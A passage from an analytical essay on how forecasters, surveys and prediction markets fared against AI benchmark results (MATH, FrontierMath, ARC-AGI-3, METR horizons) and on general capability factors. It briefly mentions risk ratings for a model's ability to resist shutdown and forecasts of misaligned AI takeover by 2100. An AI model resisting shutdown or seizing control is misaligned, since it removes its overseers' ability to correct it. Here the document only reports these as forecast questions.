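Some of the same releases will also help determine the answers to the second set of MATH and MMLU questions, which resolves in 2030. The record on MATH is already above 90% and can't exceed 100%, so the 2030 answer for that benchmark is nearly settled. Any 2030 MATH forecast well below 90% is already wrong.

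### Gold in July 2025

The fourth outcome came from different models, more than two years after GPT-4. Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, held on 15 and 16 July, Epoch AI wrote that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI then solved five of the six problems, worth 35 of the 42 points if each solution gets full marks.

This makes the olympiad the most independent question in the table, but it was still connected to another surprise. After Minerva's leap on MATH, Eli Lifland reasonably moved his median date for an AI gold at the olympiad earlier, to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

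The XPT forecasts were nearly three years old by then, and people who had kept updating theirs were much less surprised. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which had a deadline of the end of 2025, stood at 82% at one point in 2025 and at 45% at another point after September 2024. A separate Manifold question, limited to the 2025 contest, stood at 52% at one point.

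Traders had specific reasons for doubt. In 2024, a DeepMind system had reached silver-medal level, and one trader posted the news with the words "It's over". Another objected that the system could not do combinatorics, a regular olympiad subject, had been lucky with the sixth problem, and had needed days, when a contestant has four and a half hours. The counterargument was that DeepMind seemed very close to gold apart from the combinatorics.

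Even the lowest of these prices, 45%, was far above the superforecasters' 2.3%. By then traders had seen several new results, including the silver medal. XPT participants could not respond to any of those results. Their low score on this question, revealed by a single announcement in July 2025, therefore measures how well they foresaw nearly three years of progress.

The prediction market on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 grew out of a public disagreement. In February 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, had both stated predictions about AI's performance at the olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had thought a gold medal more likely than Christiano did, so the result favoured him. The 2025 contest was the last one that could count, and harder problems might have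 favoured Christiano.

The XPT question, the Manifold markets and the bet were all settled over the same two days in July. Someone following all of them would have seen several forecasts go against the sceptics because of one event.

The gold medal had less effect on Metaculus. The question about an open-source AI opened in March 2021. An early 2025 copy of its page showed 284 forecasters and a median of 7 April 2026, with half of their probability between February 2025 and March 2028. On Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), about a prize for AI that performs at olympiad level, forecasters gave 2025 a 17% chance before the contest. The same page listed a median of January 2026 for a publicly available language model to win gold, and June 2026 for an open-source system.

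The experimental models that Google and OpenAI used in July 2025 were neither open-source nor, on a strict reading, publicly available, so their success did not by itself make a median forecast of 2026 wrong. Any comparison between a Metaculus forecaster and an XPT participant would have to account for this, because the Metaculus forecaster might have expected a laboratory to win gold privately months before anyone could download the model.

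### The rest of the 38 questions

By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

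The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on both climate questions. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have expected technology in general to develop faster, which would help on AI benchmarks and hurt on hydrogen. Two climate questions and four AI outcomes are too few to distinguish these explanations. The tournament also drew its experts from several fields, so their AI and climate medians may come largely from different people.

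The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

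The two groups can be equal overall even though one gave much more probability to the AI outcomes, because those four outcomes make up only 10.5% of the 38 questions. If every question counts equally, a lead of one standard deviation on all four would change the overall average by about 0.11, which is less than the 0.18 the institute found to be insignificant. A real difference in judgement about AI could easily go undetected in the overall average, as could an equally large advantage for superforecasters on some other small set of questions.

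Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change works very well on such questions. It would have worked badly on MATH, where it would have predicted that the 50.3% record at the time would still stand in 2024. The rule can still score well on average because it is slightly better than people on many questions where little changes, even though it is much worse on a few others.

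The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change" and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel, but it helps little when most people are wrong in the same direction. Both groups gave less than a 50% chance to what happened on each of the four AI outcomes.

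### Accuracy and beliefs about danger

The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

One argument for trusting the lower numbers came before any of the 38 results. For distant questions, the tournament had used reciprocal scoring, which gives people credit for predicting what other forecasters will say. A commenter on the institute's summary noted that the people who did best at this also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk, and that skill at reciprocal scoring might correlate with accuracy.

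The outcomes did not support this. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-run questions and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

There could still be a connection between forecasts of AI progress and views about AI in particular, because the score over all 38 questions also covers topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and the AI outcomes have too little weight in it to show much. But forecasters who expect faster progress do not always expect higher risk. Samotsvety, the team that Steinhardt had paid for forecasts, gave lower MATH forecasts than the Hypermind crowd. Yet according to another comment in the same discussion, it put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided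 no earlier catastrophe prevented it. XPT superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The two questions are not the same, and Samotsvety may have made its estimate after seeing Minerva.

More AI questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Another is when a single AI system will meet four conditions: pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance of such a system by 2060. If one appears before 2030, Bostrom might well call it general intelligence,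 and that single release would settle both questions.

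## Have releases since late 2024 settled groups of forecasts in the same way?

Some have come close, but no later case is as clear as Minerva or GPT-4. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 made one set of forecasts obsolete within weeks. By the end of 2025, though, models from at least two other companies held records in the same survey, and the forecasts were mostly close to correct. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra settled several questions at once, although traders had already considered one of them nearly certain.

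### A survey that o3 interrupted

AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, surveyed people from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. After filtering, 421 respondents remained, most of them recruited through its newsletter and X posts. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Of the 73% who claimed some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which might suggest that the group would guess too high.

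OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, so *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) could compare answers from before and after the news. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%.

o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which the record was 55%. The score didn't count in the survey, which allowed only one attempt per problem, because o3 had five attempts at each and kept the best one. The survey had this rule because a programmer fixing real software can't check each attempt against the hidden tests. The single-attempt record rose to 62% in December.

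The record score on RE-Bench rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, set by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is an expert's solution. Even so, respondents who answered after the o3 announcement generally gave higher forecasts for RE-Bench too.

The announcement mattered most for FrontierMath, where the outcome at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. People who answered before o3 had a median of about 11%, some 30 percentage points too low. Epoch AI gives this gap only as "around 30%", which could also mean 30% of the outcome and so a median of 28.5%, but Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% had already passed the earlier median. Epoch AI puts the median from after o3 around 10% too high, which would make it about 51% if both gaps are in percentage points.

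The median of all respondents was 40%, less than a point from the outcome, in large part because it combined these two groups. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the survey's leaderboard who answered before the o3 announcement and 275 who answered after. If the survey had closed the day before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have missed by nearly as much as the Hypermind crowd's MATH forecast, which was off by 37.6 points. If it had opened the day after, the forecast would have been too high.

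Some of the later overestimate probably came from a difference in measurement. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, but the organisers resolved the question with Epoch AI's tests, on which o3's best score was 18.7%. Respondents who extrapolated from 24% started about 5 points too high.

The organisers also ranked the early and late forecasters separately, so that people competed against others with the same information. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worked on the survey, came 41st of 413 overall and 8th among the 138 who had answered before o3.

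o3 also caused problems for prediction markets. The top range in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 30% to 100%, and by mid-January 2025 traders had put 89% of their probability there, so the market provided little information. Manifold opened a replacement with finer ranges. In late October 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 57% chance to a result below 35% and only 9% to the correct range, 40% to 45%. They did worse than the survey's median despite having ten more months of news than its respondents.

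### Five benchmarks at the end of 2025

| Benchmark | Record given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Model behind the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | Not named |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Not named |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | Not named |

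Epoch AI published these medians and outcomes but named a model only for RE-Bench, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro had attempted five of the seven tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the survey, attributes the Cybench result, 32 of 39 tasks solved, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. So Google and Anthropic each held at least one record, whereas OpenAI's o3 had caused the upset a year earlier.

The forecasts also missed in different directions. Four outcomes were above the median forecast and one was below it, and the gap was close to zero on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. By contrast, the crowd's 2021 forecasts were far too low on both MATH and MMLU.

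Each of the larger misses has an explanation specific to its benchmark. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The survey's organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 27 points above the stated record. Adding the same rise to 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Epoch AI adds that many respondents expected laboratories to keep quiet about high scores to avoid drawing attention to their models' hacking abilities.

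On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as duplicating slides, the size of the forecasting error depends on whether one uses the first published outcome, 66.3%, or the later one, 72.6%. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, so the forecasts and the outcome refer to somewhat different tests.

SWE-bench Verified was the benchmark that respondents overestimated. Some started from 72%, which was o3's five-attempt score and not a valid record. The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake in its scenario *AI 2027*, where it forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best actual score at that point was 74.5%. Eli Lifland worked on both the scenario and the survey, so the two overestimates aren't fully independent.

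Cotra's forecasts suggest that o3 was a narrower surprise than GPT-4. She registered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. If o3 had brought progress forward on every benchmark, forecasts made without knowing about it should have been too low on all of them. She finished third in the survey, ahead of nearly everyone who had seen the o3 results.

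AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% to the same rise in model autonomy, meaning the ability to act and resist shutdown without human help. Both rises happened within months, as OpenAI's Deep Research system reached medium in cybersecurity and o3-mini, a smaller model from the o3 family, reached medium in autonomy. The o3 family thus affected questions about danger as well as mathematics, but on these two questions the median respondent had correctly considered a rise more likely than not.

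A third rating, on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, shows how much a question's result can depend on who resolves it. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and the organisers said they would have to call the question ambiguous. But Epoch AI's later table lists it as a yes, apparently because GPT-5.2 met the old standard. The median respondent had given a yes a 30% chance.

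The median forecast for revenue was further off, in proportion, than any of the five benchmark medians. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated baseline, as respondents saw a figure of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, which Epoch AI now estimates was $6.4 billion. But even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8 times. The median forecast for public concern about technology was more than three times too high. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

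### Why 149 intervals are one test

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast, so over many questions about four in five should contain the outcome.

| Question | Intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
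| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome, which looks like almost perfect calibration. Including the last two questions lowers the share to 702 of 906 (77%). Epoch AI doesn't say whether it recalculated the OSWorld share after revising that outcome.

These hundreds of forecasts are not independent tests. Treating the 149 RE-Bench forecasts as independent would give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 149), or 3.3 percentage points. The observed 86.6% would then be two standard errors above 80%, which would suggest that the respondents made their intervals slightly too wide.

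But all 149 people were forecasting the same number, and there was only one outcome, 1.13. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. If the outcome had been 1.5, every interval with an upper end between 1.13 and 1.5 would have missed. If all respondents had given the same interval, the share would have been either 0% or 100%, however good their judgement. The 3.3 points describe how much the share might vary with a different sample of respondents, but what matters for calibration is how much it might vary with a different outcome.

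The table therefore has only seven outcomes, and they aren't fully separate tests. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so people who expected high scores on one benchmark tended to expect them on others.

### Two surprises for an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

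The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, and that the question will resolve to at least that figure. This single result exceeded the median forecast for 2026 by 19 points and matched the median for 2030 five years early.

The large percentage jump came from a few problems. A commenter on the post points out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so each is worth 6.7 points. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, which by the commenter's count added two to the total that any model had solved. A median of 14% corresponds to about two problems.

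The panel's next near-miss concerned the 80% time horizon, which the organisation METR uses to measure AI. It is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the institute opened a new survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3.

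On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the survey closed on 11 May, so a few respondents may have taken the result into account. The institute's summary gives one median for each group, without the before-and-after split that made AI Digest's survey so informative.

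Within three weeks of the survey's opening, Mythos supplied 1.6 of the 1.9 hours of growth that experts had expected for the whole of 2026, but it settled less than that timing suggests. Unless METR revises its measurements, the public's median is already 6 minutes too low. The experts' median, however, was still 18 minutes above the new record. Another model could pass it in the almost eight months left in the year, and the experts may well turn out to have been too cautious.

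### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games with no instructions in which a system must work out the rules and goal by playing. When ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that maintains ARC-AGI-3, launched the benchmark in March, it reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI.

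Traders on Manifold had bet on several relevant questions before the release. *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* has deadlines from July 2026 to January 2029. Two other markets on the same benchmark are *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* and *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*. FrontierMath appears in *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. The last column below applies the published rules to Astra's scores, but the people who run the markets may decide differently.

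| Question | Probability before Astra | Date | Answer after Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before January 2027 | 52% | 17 June 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3 | 32% | 1 May 2026 | Points to yes |
| A model at or above the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | 16% | 1 May 2026 | Depends on the wording |
| 80% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2026 | 98.9% | 16 June 2026 | Yes |

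The ARC-AGI-3 deadlines are the closest recent match to the nested questions that one large jump can answer at once. In June, traders put the probability at 52% for the January 2027 deadline and at 81%, 87%, 88% and 91% for the next four. Astra's score resolves all five as yes. It also affects the company question, so traders could have won or lost bets in both markets depending on whether they expected this one result.

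By mid-June, eleven weeks before Astra's release, traders had almost no doubt, by contrast, that the record on FrontierMath's Tier 4 would reach 80%. That would have been a bold forecast at the end of 2025, when the record was 18.8%. Astra raised the records on both benchmarks, but only the ARC-AGI-3 result could have surprised anyone who had followed the news, so counting both as surprises would overstate how much the release revealed about forecasters.

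### 62.7% or 99.9%

Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, for instance by passing the model the state of a game and controlling what it can remember from earlier moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has selected. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000.

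The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so that is the like-for-like comparison. OpenAI had already complained about this harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard, while Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

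A question with a threshold of 50% resolves the same way under either score, but for any threshold between 62.7% and 99.9%, the outcome depends on which harness the question allows. Naming the official leaderboard as the resolution source doesn't remove the ambiguity, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses.

Question writers have taken different positions on such tools. The creator of the market on companies leaned towards excluding third-party harnesses, because the question would otherwise become a race to submit one for verification. A trader replied that nobody could objectively define "scaffolding", another word for such software. The Provider Adapter falls between the two positions, since ARC Prize ran the test itself but the adapter uses features specific to OpenAI. AI Digest's survey for 2026 permits scaffolding if it gives the AI no unfair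 advantage over the humans in the comparison and costs no more than paying a person for the same work.

The human-baseline question is harder still to resolve, because the answer depends on more than the choice of harness. The Manifold question resolves yes if any model matches or beats that baseline in 2026, according to ARC Prize's own evaluation. If that means an overall score of 100%, Astra fell short with both harnesses, by 37.3 points with one and 0.1 with the other. But ARC Prize also writes that Astra surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, using fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. A resolver could reasonably rely on that statement and answer yes.

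ARC Prize changed the human baseline while people were trading. It originally compared AI systems with the second-best human on each level and gave no credit for doing better than that. One trader tried a game and finished its eight levels in 469 moves, against a baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6% because they took more moves than the baseline on a couple of levels. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median human and allowed scores of up to 115% on a level. At least one trader sold a position because of the change. The creator of the market on deadlines was annoyed but adopted the new rules, since nobody outside ARC Prize could recalculate scores under the old ones.

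The same ambiguity affects less formal forecasts. A commenter on Hacker News quotes François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, as saying that he had expected a leading model to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year and that Astra's progress was about twice as fast. A score of 99.9% counts as saturation, but 62.7% does not. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* observed, with some irony, that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of 2026 if the trend line were extended. That forecast is still open with the Standard harness.

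### The survey for 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again, with a closing date of 25 January 2026, and asked for the highest score in 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks into one number. The record at the time was 154. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median of 169 for the end of the year. Manifold had a market on the same question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*. By 19 April, it showed about a 10% chance of a final result below 165, 18% for 165 to 170, and the rest above 170.

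Epoch AI gave Astra a score of 167 in September. This rules out the ranges below 165, but the question remains open until 31 December. The score was also slightly lower than Cotra and most traders expected for the end of the year, with almost four months to go. Astra looked like a leap on ARC-AGI-3, but across benchmarks as a whole it was roughly where forecasters had expected.

Cotra's other predictions for 2026 also show progress coming from several directions. In each of five areas, she had named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about 20%. She scored all ten on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), before Astra came out. She counted two of the easier tasks as clearly achieved. Anthropic's Claude models had completed Pokémon games in May and June, and several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026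 Mathematical Olympiad. An AI had probably also made a passable visual novel, but she found no convincing four-minute film and no sign that an AI had organised a wedding. She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her forecasts, and video and logistics to be roughly on track.

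## How closely do AI benchmark results move together?

A single model release is more likely to upset forecasts on several benchmarks if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Researchers have tested for this pattern with a method borrowed from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a single underlying ability, g, to explain this. The AI counterpart of g is a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in systems' scores across benchmarks.

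### From a table of scores to one factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The scores below, out of 100, are from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Long HotPotQA tests whether a model can answer a question about a long text, Task Interference tests whether it can handle a change of task mid-conversation, and ARC-AGI-2 tests whether it can solve abstract visual puzzles.

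| Model | Long HotPotQA | Task Interference | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.2 | 96.2 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 87.5 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 94.8 | 5.9 |
| o4-mini | 80.2 | 93.3 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 46.1 | 78.8 | 5.3 |

Principal component analysis first puts the columns on the same scale by subtracting the benchmark's average from each score and dividing by the benchmark's standard deviation. Each benchmark then has a variance of 1, so the three together have a variance of 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). In this table its variance is 2.13, or 71% of the total. That share would be 100% if the three benchmarks rose and fell in exact proportion, and about 33% if they were unrelated and the sample of models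 were very large.

Much of that 71% comes from one weak model, Grok 4 Fast. The correlation between the first two columns is 0.86, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none. Without Grok 4 Fast, it falls to 0.10. A sample that mixes strong and weak models can therefore produce a large general factor even if the ranking of the best models varies widely between benchmarks.

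Factor analysis is a close relative that splits each score into a shared part and a part peculiar to the benchmark:

score of model i on benchmark k = λ(k) × g(i) + e(i, k)

Here g(i) is the model's general capability, λ(k) is the benchmark's loading on that factor, and e(i, k) is the part of the score the factor doesn't explain. With scores on a common scale, the squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, and the product of two benchmarks' loadings is the correlation it implies between them. In their main analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues found a loading of 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. The factor explains 89% of the variance on GPQA Diamond and 59% on Humanity's Last Exam, and implies a correlation of 0.72 between them.

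Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors are real. They generate random tables of the same size and keep only factors larger than 95% of their random counterparts.

### How large the general factor is

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. MATH depended almost entirely on the reasoning factor, while MMLU drew on both reasoning and comprehension. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which the researchers put down to the small sample.

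A year later, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reported that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance among 77 models on eight benchmarks, and that the first three together explained about 97%. All 77 were base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. A separate analysis that included instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4 gave similar results, although Burnell and colleagues had found that instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at next-word prediction.

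The 2026 studies mostly support one dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models, and parallel analysis supported no second factor. But the size of a general factor depends on which tests are included. They used only benchmarks with results for more than 100 models, and their own visual puzzle test, run on ten models, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of the standard benchmarks.

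In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) obtained 79.4% from 12 benchmarks. The analysis used the 96 configurations, out of 421 in the dataset, that had scores on all 12. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. This study and the one by Haznitrama and colleagues both took their scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had used separate datasets.

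Zhu also tested how well the other benchmarks predict one left out of the analysis. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average score on the other 11 explained 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors instead of that average reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations, although no test for the number of factors had justified more than one. With another type of prediction method, the average did better than the three factors. The scores may contain some useful structure beyond general capability, but most of the predictive accuracy comes from a single number.

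Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reported the largest figure from the smallest sample. One component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. He collected the scores mainly from developers' own reports, which do not all use the same testing methods.

Other datasets are more consistent with additional dimensions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance and that up to three components are larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a borderline second component that distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks, where they act over many steps, but bad at vision. Creative work may have its own general factor. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor explained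 81.5% of the variance among 83 models across six creative domains, and 76.8% after the researchers removed the effect of abstract reasoning ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index places all models and benchmarks on a single scale, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Because this method assumes that capability has a single dimension, the index cannot be used to test how closely benchmark results move together. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that its data cannot show whether capability has one dimension or several, because different benchmarks cover such different sets of models.

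### Is the factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then declined. On his five benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He could extend the comparison to later models, including the reasoning model o1, on four of the benchmarks. On those four, the share fell from 92% to 80% and then to 64%.

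His explanation is that laboratories first improved their models in the same way, by making them larger, and then began to specialise. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a possible sign of a similar change among coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Overall ability explained about half of the variation in which problems they solved. A second component explained 7.3% and separated agents from before and after 2025 almost perfectly.

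But the evidence for a decline is weak. The 64% figure comes from four models, too few for parallel analysis, and Krakauer calls the result descriptive. No second factor passed parallel analysis in any period he could check. When he added models one at a time in order of release, the general factor's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a test, their scores have less room to differ, and a narrower range of scores lowers correlations, as leaving out Grok 4 Fast did in the table above.

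### Scores, records and errors

All these percentages describe differences between models, and forecasting questions are usually about records. With MATH and MMLU as the example, one can ask about three separate correlations:

- Between scores: do models that do well on MATH also do well on MMLU?
- Between record jumps: when the MATH record rises sharply, does the MMLU record do so in the same period?
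- Between forecast errors: when the MATH record turns out higher than people forecast, does the MMLU record too?

How much evidence a set of questions provides about forecasters depends on the correlation between the forecast errors, not between the results. If everyone correctly expects the records on two benchmarks to rise by 10 points, the records move together perfectly, but the forecasts have no error in common.

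A made-up example shows how much the correlation between benchmark scores can differ from the correlation between forecasters' errors. Suppose that models' general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each benchmark adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between scores on two benchmarks is then 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8, close to the average of 0.79 in Zhu's data. Now suppose forecasters can predict the general capability of next year's best model with a standard error of 3 points, but know nothing about the benchmark-specific part. The correlation between their errors on the two benchmarks is only 3² / (3² + 5²) = 0.26. If they could also predict the benchmark-specific part with a standard error of 1 point, the correlation would be 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9, so a strong general factor is compatible with either weakly or strongly correlated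 errors.

Model size is one reason why benchmark scores may correlate more than surprises do. When a developer releases small, medium and large versions of a model, the large version predictably tends to score highest on every benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks across 4,395 models. Removing the effect of size lowered it to 0.48.

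Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on 17 benchmarks, but warns that sparse data covering many years will raise such figures, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, which reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. The same kind of adjustment to Zhu's data lowered the general factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of that drop is very uncertain (95% interval: −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points).

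Forecasters may already expect the trend, so scores with the trend removed better reflect what surprised them. A large factor remains in these adjusted scores, which is some reason to think that forecast errors on different benchmarks are positively correlated. But researchers fit these trends with hindsight. Krakauer's trend for MATH is 34 points a year, whereas the Hypermind crowd of 2021 expected a rise of 5.8 points in the first round. Much of what now counts as trend was a surprise at the time, so the crowd's errors could have been more strongly correlated than the adjusted scores suggest.

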